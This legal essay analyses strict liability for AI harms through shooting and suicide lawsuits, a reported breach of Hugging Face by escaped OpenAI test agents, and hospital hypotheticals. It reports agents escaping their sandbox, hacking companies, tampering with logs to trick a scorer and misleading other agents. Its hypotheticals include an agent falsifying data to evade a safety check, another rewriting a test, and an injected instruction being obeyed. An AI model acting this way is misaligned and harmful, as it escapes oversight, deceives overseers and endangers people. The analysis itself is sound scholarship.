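### Planning help from an ordinary chatbot

The lawsuits so far over attacks by users mostly concern much more ordinary help. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured others, including Elizabeth Mall, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. According to Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), ChatGPT identified guns from images the gunman had uploaded, explained how to operate them, discussed how many victims would attract national attention and told him when the student union was busiest. Phoenix Ikner, who is charged with the shooting, has pleaded not guilty, according to a TVP World report on another suit over the attack. OpenAI responded to that suit by saying that ChatGPT had provided publicly available information and had not encouraged anything illegal.

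Even if all of Mall's allegations are true, the capability description would not cover her injuries. Knowing when a building is busy is not a dangerous ability, and neither is explaining how a common firearm works, which a gun shop or an instruction manual can also do. Mall says that ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun shortly before the attack, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman switched to a handgun. A court would therefore have to consider whether ChatGPT's other help contributed to her injuries. The broad description would cover her injuries if ChatGPT's help contributed to the attack in any way.

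Under the control description, Mall could point to OpenAI's statement, which she quotes, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". That suggests a risk that remains despite precautions. But most of her complaint suggests that precautions could remove the risk. She alleges that OpenAI's engineers can "adjust the dial" on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, and that they control its memory and the system that refers threatening conversations to human reviewers. She also lists safer designs that she says were available. These allegations help with a product liability claim, for which she needs to show a defect. They would hurt a claim for abnormally dangerous activity, because reasonable care can eliminate a risk that engineers can remove by changing a setting.

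This may be one reason why the victims have not relied on that doctrine. Mall's first three counts are for negligent design, defective design and failure to warn. She calls ChatGPT "inherently dangerous to persons or property", but she does so to support punitive damages on her product claims. Her summary of the conduct for which she wants to hold OpenAI liable includes negligent testing, negligent entrustment and inadequate safety systems, but does not mention an abnormally dangerous activity.

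Other people have sued over the same shooting. Martin reported in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (2026) that the widow sued in May, and that prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on where and when there would be the most potential victims. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

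Victims of a February 2026 school shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes their claims as negligence, product liability and other violations. They also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No reported claim in the Florida or Tumbler Ridge suits is for strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity.

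The choice between negligence and strict liability would affect which evidence matters in the Tumbler Ridge case. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 after repeated descriptions of gun violence, and that its staff discussed calling the police but decided not to. That is important evidence of negligence, but it would be irrelevant to strict liability. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Under strict liability, this would matter only as evidence of how little the chatbot contributed. OpenAI also says that the shooter complained about the new version of ChatGPT, announced a switch to other AI tools and then used ChatGPT over 90% less, which supports an argument that the shooter could have found the same help elsewhere.

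IT之家 cites earlier reporting that ChatGPT explained how to make a 3D-printed gun. That is closer to a dangerous ability than knowing when a building is busy, but it would still fall outside the covered risk if a court limited that risk to weapons of mass harm.

The present disputes are largely about whether OpenAI owed the victims any duty. The company told a Florida court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another Florida suit, a widow is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the victims claimed abnormally dangerous activity, they would not have to prove that OpenAI should have warned anyone. But under the capability description, they would have to name an ability that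 makes ChatGPT abnormally dangerous and show that it helped to cause the shooting. That would be very difficult when the help consisted of facts that anyone could look up.

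## Harm from AI systems acting on their own

When an AI system causes harm on its own, the developer cannot blame a criminal, which would be its main defense in a weapons case. Such misaligned actions are the central case under the control description, but the capability description covers them only if a dangerous ability, such as hacking, caused the harm.

The best-documented example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The conduct fits both descriptions, but most of the losses may not be the kind of harm that strict liability covers under the harm-within-the-risk limit.

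### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

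Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that the company's services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account.

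In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used two of these accounts in the attack and only read data in the other two. The chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

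OpenAI learned of this late. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the intruder might have taken its data. An internal alarm went off on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruder. It said so publicly the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This gave the team too much credit, because the alarm concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

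*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the breach "a significant security incident". The company described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and said they had gone to extreme lengths to find its answers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request and concluded that the motive was different, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scoring program into accepting those answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

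On either account, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. The lack of intent would be no defense to strict liability, and it makes the breach a clear case of misaligned action. The breach also fits the capability description if the court counts advanced hacking as a dangerous ability.

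OpenAI's report also strengthens the case for negligence. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission. An alarm on June 27 led staff to the same test, and they let it continue. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that running the agents with the instructions and software of its public products could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure.

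That finding suggests that care can remove most of the risk, which a developer could use as an argument against strict liability. But a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk, and a company cannot measure a model's full hacking ability while other safeguards block its attempts to hack. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing, so carelessness at OpenAI is not the whole explanation.

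### Whether the losses are of the right kind

Strict liability mainly covers physical harm, and no report mentions anyone hurt in the breach. The stolen code and test data were valuable, but Hugging Face still had its copies, so the theft would be hard to classify as property damage.

Hugging Face has a better argument about its servers, because they are physical property and the company had to rebuild some of them before it could trust them again. OpenAI could reply that the hardware still worked and only the software needed replacing. Even if a court accepted Hugging Face's argument, the damage to the servers would be a small part of what the breach cost. Much of the rest would be the time of its staff and outside specialists, which is a purely financial loss unless it results from damage to the machines.

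The claim by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the group that sued OpenAI in September, is further from the covered risk. According to Lotz, LASST argues in its suit that OpenAI's business practices diverted work and resources to responding to the incident. The cost of responding to somebody else's break-in is not physical harm. This may not matter to LASST, which wants an injunction under California statutes. But one of those statutes, the computer crime law, requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly, which strict liability would not. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew about the access or were willfully blind to it.

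A court could accept that rogue agents create a serious risk of physical harm and still reject Hugging Face's claim. Forlini points out that a similar breach might hit a hospital. That possibility could help show that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous. But under the Second Restatement, strict liability covers only the kind of harm whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and copied code is a different kind of harm from a patient's death.

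The Third Restatement's wording is a little better for Hugging Face, which could argue that its loss and the feared harm had the same source, a system breaking into computers that nobody told it to enter. But § 20 counts only a risk of *physical* harm. If that risk is what makes the activity abnormally dangerous, a theft of data does not result from it, even though the same conduct could have killed someone elsewhere. Porcaro thinks it "isn't outrageous" to imagine courts stretching the doctrine, especially where an attack on computers leads to physical harm. Courts would not have to stretch it to cover a patient whose treatment stopped because an agent had shut down the hospital's systems.

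### Small harms and the fear of catastrophe

In Weil's drug trial, an AI system manipulates people into taking part. Its conduct is much less dramatic than the Hugging Face breach but, unlike the breach, causes physical harm. The participants who fell ill would have to rely on the control description, because the system used only ordinary persuasion.

Participants who fell ill would first have to show that the manipulation led to their illness, since an honest trial of the same drug would also have made some people ill. Suppose the system signed up 800 people, 500 of whom would have volunteered if it had told them the truth, and one in ten became seriously ill. Of the 80 who fell ill, about 50 would have taken the drug anyway, so only the other 30 or so could trace their illness to the system's misconduct. A participant could prove this with the messages the system sent and evidence that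 they would have refused if they had known the real risk.

The developer would then argue that the harm is too small and ordinary. People who call frontier AI abnormally dangerous often have a catastrophe in mind, such as a system that escapes human control and kills many people. Misleading recruitment is nothing like that, and dishonest human recruiters do it too. The developer could cite *Foster*, where the rancher lost partly because the vibration reaching the mink was no stronger than the disturbances of ordinary life.

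The small size of a harm is a weak defense on its own. If a blast throws a pebble that cracks a windshield, that harm is as much within the risk of blasting as a boulder crushing a house. But the small harm must come from the same danger as the large one. In *Foster* it did not, because a faint thud more than two miles away could not have become a flying rock. Weil argues that the drug trial is different and calls it a "near miss". The system's behavior has shown that it will deceive people to complete its task. A system that better understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and then do far more damage.

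This argument depends on whether the two kinds of conduct have the same cause. A system that lies to fill a recruitment quota may have no tendency to seek power. The records of the Hugging Face breach contain evidence for both sides. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, which is the sort of deception people fear from a much more capable system. But OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. A plaintiff would need expert evidence that the lesser deception and the greater one have the same cause, such as training that rewards results however the system gets them.

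The sick trial participants would do better to base strict liability on the danger that systems which pursue their tasks by forbidden means can cause serious physical harm on any scale. Their own illness would then be an example of that danger. Emphasizing the worst possible outcome could help them show the highly significant risk that § 20 requires, but if the court holds that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it might kill millions, the developer can say that the illness of a few trial participants is outside that risk.

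The question matters more under Weil's full proposal, which in near-miss cases would add punitive damages to the award for the smaller harm that occurred, to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. If the harm-within-the-risk limit excluded the smaller harm, there would be no award, and so no punitive damages.

### Conduct that nobody predicted

Developers may also say that nobody could have predicted what their system did. OpenAI's report attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test tasks, models that keep working for very long periods, and messages from some agents that misled others. Such an argument can defeat a negligence claim. Its effect is less clear under the control description, where the inability to predict a system's behavior is part of the reason for strict liability.

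*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026), the most detailed treatment of the subject, deals with negligence claims for personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. It imagines a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have foreseen this particular failure. In states where judges look closely at the facts before deciding whether a defendant owed the victim any duty, the case could end without reaching a jury.

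Abungu thinks this would be unfair because developers choose to build systems whose behavior they cannot predict. Engineers always leave some things out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers leave out much more. In reinforcement learning, they specify what earns a reward and let the model learn how to earn it. They could use simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but these are usually less accurate.

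Abungu would therefore have judges treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the specific harm was foreseeable enough to justify liability.

One objection is that developers spend heavily on research into how their models work, which suggests that they have not chosen to ignore the problem. Abungu replies that this research mostly tries to repair a difficulty that developers created by putting performance first. A stronger objection is that no decision tree can do what a frontier model does, so a developer must either build an unpredictable system or not build a frontier system. Abungu nearly accepts this, writing that the choices that make agents opaque are "the reason the technology functions as it does".

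That concession weakens a negligence claim, since a developer is hardly careless for failing to use a method that would not work. But it helps the case for strict liability. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because a contractor cannot use explosives without some danger, however careful the crew is. If the same is true of autonomous agents, Abungu's argument supports strict liability better than it supports relaxing the rules of negligence.

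However, Abungu's categories would be much too wide for strict liability. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction together include nearly every injury an agent could cause, so they amount to the broad description of the risk. That breadth matters little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff still has to prove carelessness. Strict liability does not require that proof, so the definition of the covered risk has to exclude harms that strict liability should not cover.

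The word "unpredictability" is too broad because, like Henson's test, it would cover almost any surprise, including accidents in which the system behaved perfectly. Suppose an agent sends a large but normal amount of data through an office network, an unknown fault makes the router overheat, and the building burns down. Nobody predicted the fire, but the agent did only what its user wanted.

The same description would exclude some of the clearest cases. Since July 2026, everyone in the industry has known that agents may attack outside companies to cheat on a test. If an agent did this again, the developer could argue that the harm was now predictable and therefore outside the risk. It would be absurd for liability to shrink as a danger became better known. Flying rock is entirely predictable, yet it is the standard example of harm a blaster must pay for.

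A court could avoid both problems by defining the covered risk by the system's conduct instead of by people's ignorance of it. The risk might be that a system will pursue a task by means that its developer does not want and cannot reliably prevent. This definition covers the drug trial and the Hugging Face breach but not the fire. Under § 522, an unexpected sequence of events is no defense when the harm is of the expected kind, so nobody needs to have predicted which company the agents would attack or how.

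The breach was less surprising than OpenAI's phrase suggests. In the same report, OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, a "long-standing problem" that it has studied for a decade. In May, two months before the breach, an agent that could not find a file it needed searched Hugging Face's website and used someone else's exposed credential there. OpenAI may not have foreseen the scale of the breach, but agents had already cheated and gone online without permission.

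### Mother mink or wild animal

A developer might instead argue that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation. Abungu discusses Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland's view that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the causal link between a human error and the victim's harm. The argument resembles the reasoning in *Madsen*, in which the Utah court excused a blaster because the mother mink, not the explosion, had killed their kittens.

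The comparison with the mink is poor. The mink belonged to the victim, and the blaster's only connection to them was that they heard the explosion. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents on its own computers and gave them the task. In *Madsen*, the explosives were the reason for strict liability, and the mink's reaction came between the explosion and the loss. When an agent breaks into a company, the agent's own behavior is the danger, and there is no separate event like the explosion for it to react to.

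Weil compares AI systems to wild animals and also mentions dynamite. The animal is the more useful comparison here because, unlike dynamite, it can choose a target and look for a way around a barrier. A tiger acts on its own, but its owner cannot escape liability by saying that the tiger decided to bite, because the risk of that decision is the reason for strict liability.

The new California law that LASST cites already rules out the mother-mink argument. Under that law, a defendant cannot plead that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). LASST concludes in the complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The California law does not make stolen data a physical harm or decide which risk makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

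In other states, a plaintiff could again rely on § 522, which would help if several companies' agents were involved. All the agents in the Hugging Face breach were OpenAI's, and some joined after reading messages from others. If another company's agent had read those messages and joined in, OpenAI could call it an outside actor, but the agent's involvement would be just another unexpected step toward the expected harm.

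The comparison with wild animals also limits liability, because an agent can do harm as passively as the bear asleep on the highway. On July 4, 2026, a week before the breach, OpenAI's agents generated so much activity that one of the company's internal services stopped working. If they had overloaded a hospital's server instead, patients would have suffered physical harm. Under the comparison, strict liability would not cover that harm, because a badly written program with no ability to plan could have caused it too.

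The patients could answer that the agents would not have reached the hospital's server if they had stayed in the test environment where OpenAI put them. As with the bear, the result would depend on whether the covered risk is attack or escape. The control description favors the patients, because an agent that has left its test environment is already out of its developer's control, while the capability description favors the developer, because flooding a server by accident takes no hacking skill.

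A court unwilling to treat all frontier AI like wild animals could borrow the rule for domestic animals, whose owners are strictly liable only for dangerous tendencies they know about. Judges made that rule for living animals, so applying it to AI would be new. It would also make liability depend on what the developer knew, whereas the defendant's knowledge did not decide *Foster*. By late May, OpenAI had seen agents get onto the internet without permission, so a plaintiff could argue that it knew of their tendency to escape.

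OpenAI could argue from the cases on horses. If knowing that a horse bites does not make its owner strictly liable for a kick, knowing that agents cheat on tests might not make a developer strictly liable when those agents attack another company. But a horse's owner usually has little to do with why it bites. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits it had set, and that this behavior became more common over one training run. A plaintiff could fairly describe the cheating and the attack as one tendency that OpenAI had helped create.

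## Ordinary AI errors

An AI system can also kill someone by doing its user's task badly. In the suit over Bowen Wan's death, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking lamotrigine, the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

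On these accounts, ChatGPT made a mistake while helping with a medical problem. Wrong diagnoses, invented facts and faulty code are also ordinary errors. Whether strict liability covers them depends almost entirely on which description of the risk a court accepts.

### Errors without dangerous abilities

Under the capability description, an ordinary error is like a dynamite truck running over a pedestrian without the dynamite exploding. A model that misdiagnoses a patient may also be able to design pathogens, but a model without that ability could have made the same mistake. Henson's health-management tool could only score patients, yet it still passed over people who needed care.

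The same is true if a model invents a study showing that two drugs are safe together, or writes ventilator software with a bug that stops the machine. Weaker models make these mistakes too, probably more often. Ordinary errors usually come from too little ability, so they fit poorly with a description that treats ability as the danger.

Strict liability can still cover an ordinary error if the model's dangerous ability causes the harm. Suppose a hospital asks a model with advanced hacking skills to look for weaknesses in its network. The model finds a flaw, tests it, and accidentally shuts down the monitors in intensive care. The model made a mistake while doing its assigned task, but its hacking ability caused the damage, as when a traffic accident sets off a cargo of dynamite.

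The broad description covers all of these errors if they injure people or damage property, though much bad advice and faulty code only costs money. The developer would have to pay when its model misses a tumor that a careful radiologist would also have missed, although the radiologist would owe nothing. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects that strict liability for AI compensates visible harm but may discourage systems whose larger benefits are harder to see. His objection is especially strong for ordinary errors, because they come from the same everyday uses as the benefits.

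Those uses are also very common. Lawyers suing OpenAI told a California court that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, including 67.7 million in the United States. Such numbers show how many people a defect could hurt in a product liability case, but OpenAI could cite them as evidence of common usage if it faced a claim for abnormally dangerous activity.

### Whether errors and misaligned actions are the same risk

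Describing the risk in terms of control leaves room for dispute over whether it includes ordinary errors, because developers cannot reliably predict those either. Even after an error, there is often no precise explanation of why the system produced a particular answer (*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, National Law Review, 2026).

A plaintiff could add that errors and misaligned actions come from the same training. A developer that rewards confident answers may teach its model to invent a source when it has none, and one that rewards finished tasks may teach its model to report work it never did. The first looks like an ordinary error and the second like a misaligned action, but in both cases the developer rewarded behavior it did not want. If developers must pay for misaligned actions because they cannot control what their training produces, excusing them for errors seems arbitrary.

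This is the best argument for including ordinary errors, and it may well be right about the causes. But two risks can have the same cause and still be different. If a bear and a cow escape through the same rotten fence, the owner is strictly liable when the bear mauls someone, but a driver who hits the cow would normally have to prove that the owner was negligent.

Developers can also predict the rate of ordinary errors. A developer cannot say which patient its model will misdiagnose, but it can test the model on 10,000 past cases, find that it gets 300 wrong, and tell hospitals to expect an error rate of about 3% in similar cases. Hospitals know no more than that about their doctors' errors. The same test would reveal much less about misaligned actions, which may occur only when a model has the right tools and opportunity, or when the situation does not look like a test.

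Section 20 concerns how much risk remains when everyone involved is careful, including the doctor who reads the diagnosis and the engineer who tests the code. Their review catches many honest mistakes, but it is less useful if the system has falsified the test results that the engineer is checking.

The two risks may also change in opposite directions as models improve. A better model should make fewer mistakes per diagnosis, while a more capable agent can do more damage if it pursues its tasks by forbidden means. The total number of errors could still rise, because people will rely on better models for more decisions. But if a court is worried about losing control of future systems, misdiagnoses are not part of that risk.

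The plaintiff's argument does succeed in some cases that only look like ordinary errors. Suppose a coding agent cannot get the software for a medical pump to pass a safety test, so it rewrites the test, and a patient dies from the remaining bug. The agent's action was misaligned because it got around a safeguard that its developer and user both wanted. A Rhode Island measure relies on much the same distinction between misaligned actions and ordinary errors in its defense for a "capabilities failure".

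### Plausible mistakes and plain malfunctions

Some errors are so strange that no competent person would make them. Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for "behavioral malfunctions", in which a model behaves in a clearly flawed way. A court could define these as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, as conduct that violates clear and specific safety expectations, or as conduct that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

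Suppose a patient has chest pain that looks very much like indigestion, a model diagnoses indigestion, and the patient dies of a heart attack. A careful doctor might have made the same mistake. It is not a crime, and nobody expects every diagnosis to be right. But a model that looks at an X-ray of a broken wrist and tells a diabetic patient to stop taking insulin has clearly malfunctioned.

The definition based on the developer's intentions is harder to apply. Every developer intends its model to give correct diagnoses, so a court would have to read "specific" strictly to exclude the indigestion case.

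Ramakrishnan proposes the rule to improve negligence law, not to decide what strict liability covers, but the distinction is useful for both. A malfunction is better evidence of weak control than a plausible mistake, because the difficulty of medicine cannot explain it. But a malfunction is not necessarily within the risk that strict liability covers, since the brakes on a dynamite truck can also malfunction. If the covered risk is that systems pursue their tasks by means their developers do not want, the insulin advice is outside it. A court that described the risk as systems behaving in ways nobody can explain would include that advice.

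### The chatbot suicide suits

Lawsuits over suicides are harder to classify because the same conversation can look like an error, a misaligned action or the result of deliberate design.

*Garcia*, the Florida case in which the judge treated a chatbot as a product, ended without a trial. Megan Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, and the defendants have settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, JURIST reports. An appeals court is therefore unlikely to review the ruling that the chatbot is a product. Garcia had claimed negligence and strict product liability, the latter for harm to minors "arising from their foreseeable use of such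 products".

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The others include wrongful death and unfair competition. None is for an abnormally dangerous activity. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death among the theories in such suits.

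In a February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge of the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits over the Raines' objection and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. By December 1 the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

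If one of these families claimed that ChatGPT was abnormally dangerous, the capability description would probably not help them unless the court counted emotional manipulation as a dangerous ability. Under the control description, the family would have to explain why the chatbot behaved as it did. Failing to notice that a user was in crisis looks like an ordinary error, while encouraging a suicide despite training to do the opposite looks like a misaligned action. Ramakrishnan uses a chatbot that actively encourages a minor's suicide as an example of a malfunction.

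The lawyers who asked the court to group the cases mostly offer a different explanation, which is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent on it by giving it humanlike mannerisms, a tendency to agree and a lasting memory of intimate details. The *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the families, describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a defective product. This explanation has the same drawback as Elizabeth Mall's complaint over the Florida State shooting, because it suggests that reasonable care could have removed the danger. In their request, the lawyers also mention "unpredictable, biased, or even harmful outputs", which would fit the control description better.

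OpenAI's defense might help that argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. His parents allege that it also encouraged him. If a jury believed both accounts, ChatGPT's inconsistency would be evidence that OpenAI could not reliably control what its model told a suicidal teenager.

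Most of these plaintiffs would have other problems claiming strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. OpenAI would argue that § 24(a) of the Third Restatement excludes its users because they were using ChatGPT for their own benefit. Three of the first eight plaintiffs or families in the group are living users suing for themselves, and any whose injuries are only psychological would also struggle to show physical harm. First County Bank's suit, in the same group, may avoid both problems. It alleges that ChatGPT validated a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. She was a bystander, and her death is a physical harm.

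### One hospital death with three possible explanations

Cases with the same injury but different causes show most clearly why the cause matters. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent manages drug doses in a hospital. A patient weighs 110 pounds, or about 50 kilograms, and should get 100 milligrams of a sedative, at 2 milligrams per kilogram. But her record lists her weight as 110 kilograms, so the agent sets the pump to deliver 220 milligrams, and she dies.

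**An intruder directed the agent.** Someone who wanted the patient dead logged in with a nurse's stolen password and told the agent to record the higher weight. The capability description does not cover this misuse, because changing a number in a medical record takes no dangerous ability. The control description probably does not cover it either, since the agent followed an instruction that seemed to come from a nurse. The family would have a better argument if the intruder had hidden the instruction in a document and the agent had obeyed it despite training to ignore such instructions. If the intruder used a different company's model to break into the hospital, the capability description might make that company strictly liable.

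**The agent pursued a goal nobody gave it.** The hospital asked the agent to keep patients comfortable, but its training had taught it to reduce alarms from bedside monitors, and heavily sedated patients set off fewer. It entered a false patient weight to get a larger sedative dose past the pharmacy's automatic check. This is a misaligned action, so the control description covers it, but the capability description covers it only if the agent also had to hack the pump.

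The ambulance crew had written the patient's weight in pounds, and the agent copied the number as kilograms. This is an ordinary error that tired nurses also make. The capability description excludes it, and the control description probably does too.

| How the wrong weight got into the record | Capability description | Control description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder told the agent to enter it | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, unless the crime relieves the developer |
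| The agent entered it to reduce alarms | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| The agent mistook pounds for kilograms | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

These answers assume that § 24(a) does not bar the claim. The developer would say that the patient was in the hospital to benefit from treatment. Her family could reply that she came for medical care and may not have known that an AI system was setting her doses.

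### How to prove which explanation is right

The same wrong weight appears in the record in all three versions, so the family needs evidence of how it got there. The hospital's login records might show that a nurse's account was active from an unfamiliar location while the nurse was off duty. A log of the agent's actions could show which documents the agent opened before entering the weight. If the agent had correctly used 50 kilograms to calculate another drug's dose an hour earlier, a simple misreading would be less likely.

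Experts could also rerun the agent on copies of the patient's records. If it entered 110 kilograms in 80 of 1,000 runs with the original ambulance form, but never when the form said "pounds" in large letters, that would point to a misreading. To look for a hidden goal, the experts could compare calm patients with restless ones, who set off more alarms. If the agent overstates weights mainly for restless patients, a misread unit is a poor explanation, because ambulance crews write pounds for calm patients too.

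Such tests have limits. The developer may have replaced the model since the death. A failure that happens once in 100,000 cases will probably not appear in 1,000 runs, and a model may behave differently in a test. The agent's written reasoning might mention the alarms, but if it doesn't, they may still have played a part. The family would also need a medical expert to show that the patient died from the overdose rather than from her illness.

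The experts may still be unsure after all this. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that an intruder was responsible, a 25% chance that the agent was trying to reduce alarms, and a 45% chance that it misread the form. The family must show that a covered cause is more likely than not. If strict liability covers only misaligned actions, the family can show only a 25% chance and loses. If it also covers misuse, the two chances add up to 55%, which could be enough even though nobody knows which one happened. Under the broad description, the family would not have to choose among the explanations.

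Most of the evidence belongs to the hospital and the developer. National Law Review expects disputes over access to internal documents to be central to the ChatGPT cases, with plaintiffs seeking safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The pause in those cases also stopped the parties from filing motions over such evidence. A delay could matter more in the hospital case, because the family needs the experts to test the exact version of the model.

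### Claims that remain outside the limit

A family that cannot use strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities can still sue for negligence. In the hospital case, the best claim may be against the hospital, for letting software set sedative doses without anyone checking the patient's weight. The family could also sue the developer for failing to test whether its agent confused pounds with kilograms. But negligence law offers little to people who suffer only financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Under present rules, the customer may have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless, because the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss.

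Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to cases where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. That would help the defrauded customer, but not someone who loses money because a model makes an ordinary factual error. An alternative duty, based on how safe people can legitimately expect a product to be, might help both.

To establish strict product liability, the family would have to show that the agent was a product and that it was defective. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. An agent that a developer customized for one hospital might be especially hard to fit into the doctrine. The family might also struggle to identify a design defect when nobody can trace the wrong weight to a particular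 part of the model.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make negligence easier to prove. Once a plaintiff showed that an AI agent had plainly malfunctioned, a jury could infer that the developer had been negligent, without expert testimony on what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks victims of the worst malfunctions could usually find evidence of negligence without the rule. But he thinks the cost of finding it lowers the settlements they can get and may deter some from suing.

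The rule would clearly apply if the agent falsified the patient's weight to reduce alarms, since a nurse who did that could face criminal charges. It probably would not apply if the agent obeyed someone with a valid password. It is unclear whether the rule would apply to the misread unit. People can reasonably expect a medical system not to read "110 pounds" as 110 kilograms, but if the ambulance crew had written only "110", the mistake would be more like the plausible diagnosis of indigestion.

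This rule is in some tension with the control description. Inferring carelessness from a malfunction makes sense if careful developers can usually prevent malfunctions, but the argument for strict liability is that they cannot. If a developer convinces the jury that it tested the agent thoroughly and followed the best available practices, the family loses its negligence claim even under the stronger version of the rule. Strict liability under the control description would still cover the falsified weight, but probably not the misread unit.

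## Statutes that define the covered risk

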